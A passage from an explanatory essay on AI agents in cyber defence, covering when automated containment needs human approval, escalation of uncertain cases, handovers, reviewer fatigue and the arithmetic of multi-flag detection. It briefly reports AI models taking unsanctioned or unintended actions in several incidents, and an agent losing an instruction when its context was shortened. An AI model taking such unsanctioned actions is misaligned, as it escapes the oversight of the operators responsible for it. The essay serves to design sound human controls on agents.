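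| Restore a server from backup or delete files | A person, after checking what would be lost |

The second row is debatable because isolating a laptop, though reversible, changes the state of a system and so needs human approval on a strict reading. A firm that followed that reading would avoid most wrongful containments but lose much of the speed of automation. The cost calculation supports automatic isolation for ordinary laptops, but not for one that controls a factory or a patient's treatment.

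Reversible mistakes can also add up. A limit of, say, three automatic isolations an hour would stop an agent from shutting down the whole firm at the first alert. An attacker could use up the limit by setting off false alarms, so an agent that reaches it should call in a person and not just stop defending.

Defenders also have reasons to let agents act without waiting for approval. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has a blueprint for using agents in "machine-speed cyber defence". Waiting for approval does little harm during a 15-hour intrusion if someone is on duty, but it could be disastrous during a fast ransomware attack at night. For that case, the firm could approve a few actions in advance and accept some false alarms.

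American guidance is less settled. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the agency's current incident-response guide doesn't presume that defenders use AI. NIST is also developing a broader framework, and Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of it as *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. A summary in the National Law Review says organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves AI-assisted defence. Both would be useful when an agent needs an answer overnight and the usual manager is unavailable.

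### Handing over an unrecognised case

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations. This works only if something detects the uncertainty, and the document also warns that developers don't typically train LLMs to identify questions outside their knowledge. An agent may confidently mistake a new attack for a familiar one and continue without escalating. The simulated response policies described earlier could be wrong even with high confidence.

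The guidance partly addresses this by having designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Ordinary software could enforce such rules without relying on the agent's confidence. For example, it could escalate a case when the agent requests an action that isn't on the approved list, when two log sources conflict, or when suspicious activity continues after containment should have stopped it. None of these signs is infallible, but they can appear even when the agent doesn't notice that it is confused.

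Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. The NCSC issued interim advice in August 2026 after AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions in several incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the advice is to tell agents when to stop and seek approval, but not to rely on prompts alone. One reason is that a long-running agent may lose an important instruction when its scaffold shortens the context, as Claude lost its login at the defence competition.

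A useful handover would let a person continue the investigation without starting again. For the suspicious login at 3:02 a.m., it should include:

- the log records the agent relied on, and which machines and accounts it hasn't checked
- the competing explanations, such as a stolen password or a clerk working late
- what the agent has already changed, and when any temporary isolation expires
- the action it proposes, and the likely cost of waiting.

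Requiring human approval for every containment would only move the false-alarm problem to the reviewers. In the example, they would see about 59 requests, of which 9 were justified. After rejecting so many, they may start rejecting justified requests too. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He had no experimental evidence on security staff, but the Australian Signals Directorate also lists oversight fatigue among the risks.

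*Careful adoption* suggests requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well for high-stakes ones. If two agents had to agree and their errors were independent, the wrongful containments would fall from about 50 to between 2 and 3, while the correct ones would fall only from 9 to about 8. But two copies of one model could easily make the same mistake, and a second opinion, like a second attempt at an attack, helps less when the errors are not independent. For example, if neither copy knows that the administrator tests backups on Sundays, both may mistake the test for data theft.

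### Many chances to notice one intrusion

The main counterargument to the attacker's advantage is that defenders also get repeated chances, because an intrusion involves many steps and any of them could reveal it. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves k traces and the defender has an independent chance c of noticing and acting on each. Then

d = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If a failed attempt leaves 32 traces and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance of detecting the attempt, d, is 0.81, and an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt eventually succeeds only 12% of the time. If the chance of noticing each trace is 0.1%, because hardly anyone reads the logs, d is 0.03 and the attacker succeeds 78% of the time. These figures may overstate the attacker's chances, because a defender might also stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

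However, harmless activity gives the defender just as many chances to make a mistake. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes detection useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. A related option is to wait until several events in the same case look suspicious.

To illustrate this, suppose there are 10 real attacks and 990 harmless cases, each with ten related events. A mediocre agent flags 30% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones, independently:

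| Flags needed before containment | Real attacks contained (of 10) | Harmless cases contained (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 95 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

When two flags are required before containment, the agent contains most of the attacks even though it misses 70% of malicious events, and about two thirds of its containments are correct. Requiring two flags gives defenders an advantage and deals with false alarms better than trying to make every judgement nearly perfect.

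The defender's advantage depends on someone connecting the events, which the agents in LEGION often failed to do when an attack was spread across different logs. Waiting for a second flag also gives the intruder more time. If an attack is so unfamiliar that the agent misreads every step in the same way, having ten chances to notice it is little better than having one.

Brittleness can therefore favour either side. It probably favours attackers when they have many poorly monitored targets to choose from, because they can abandon the ones that confuse their agents and lose little from a failed attempt. Defenders can't choose which attacks arrive, but those who watch their networks closely can use an attacker's repeated failures as evidence and change the network in ways the attacking agent doesn't expect. Which side benefits more overall depends as much on how many organisations monitor their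 networks this closely as on how good the agents are.
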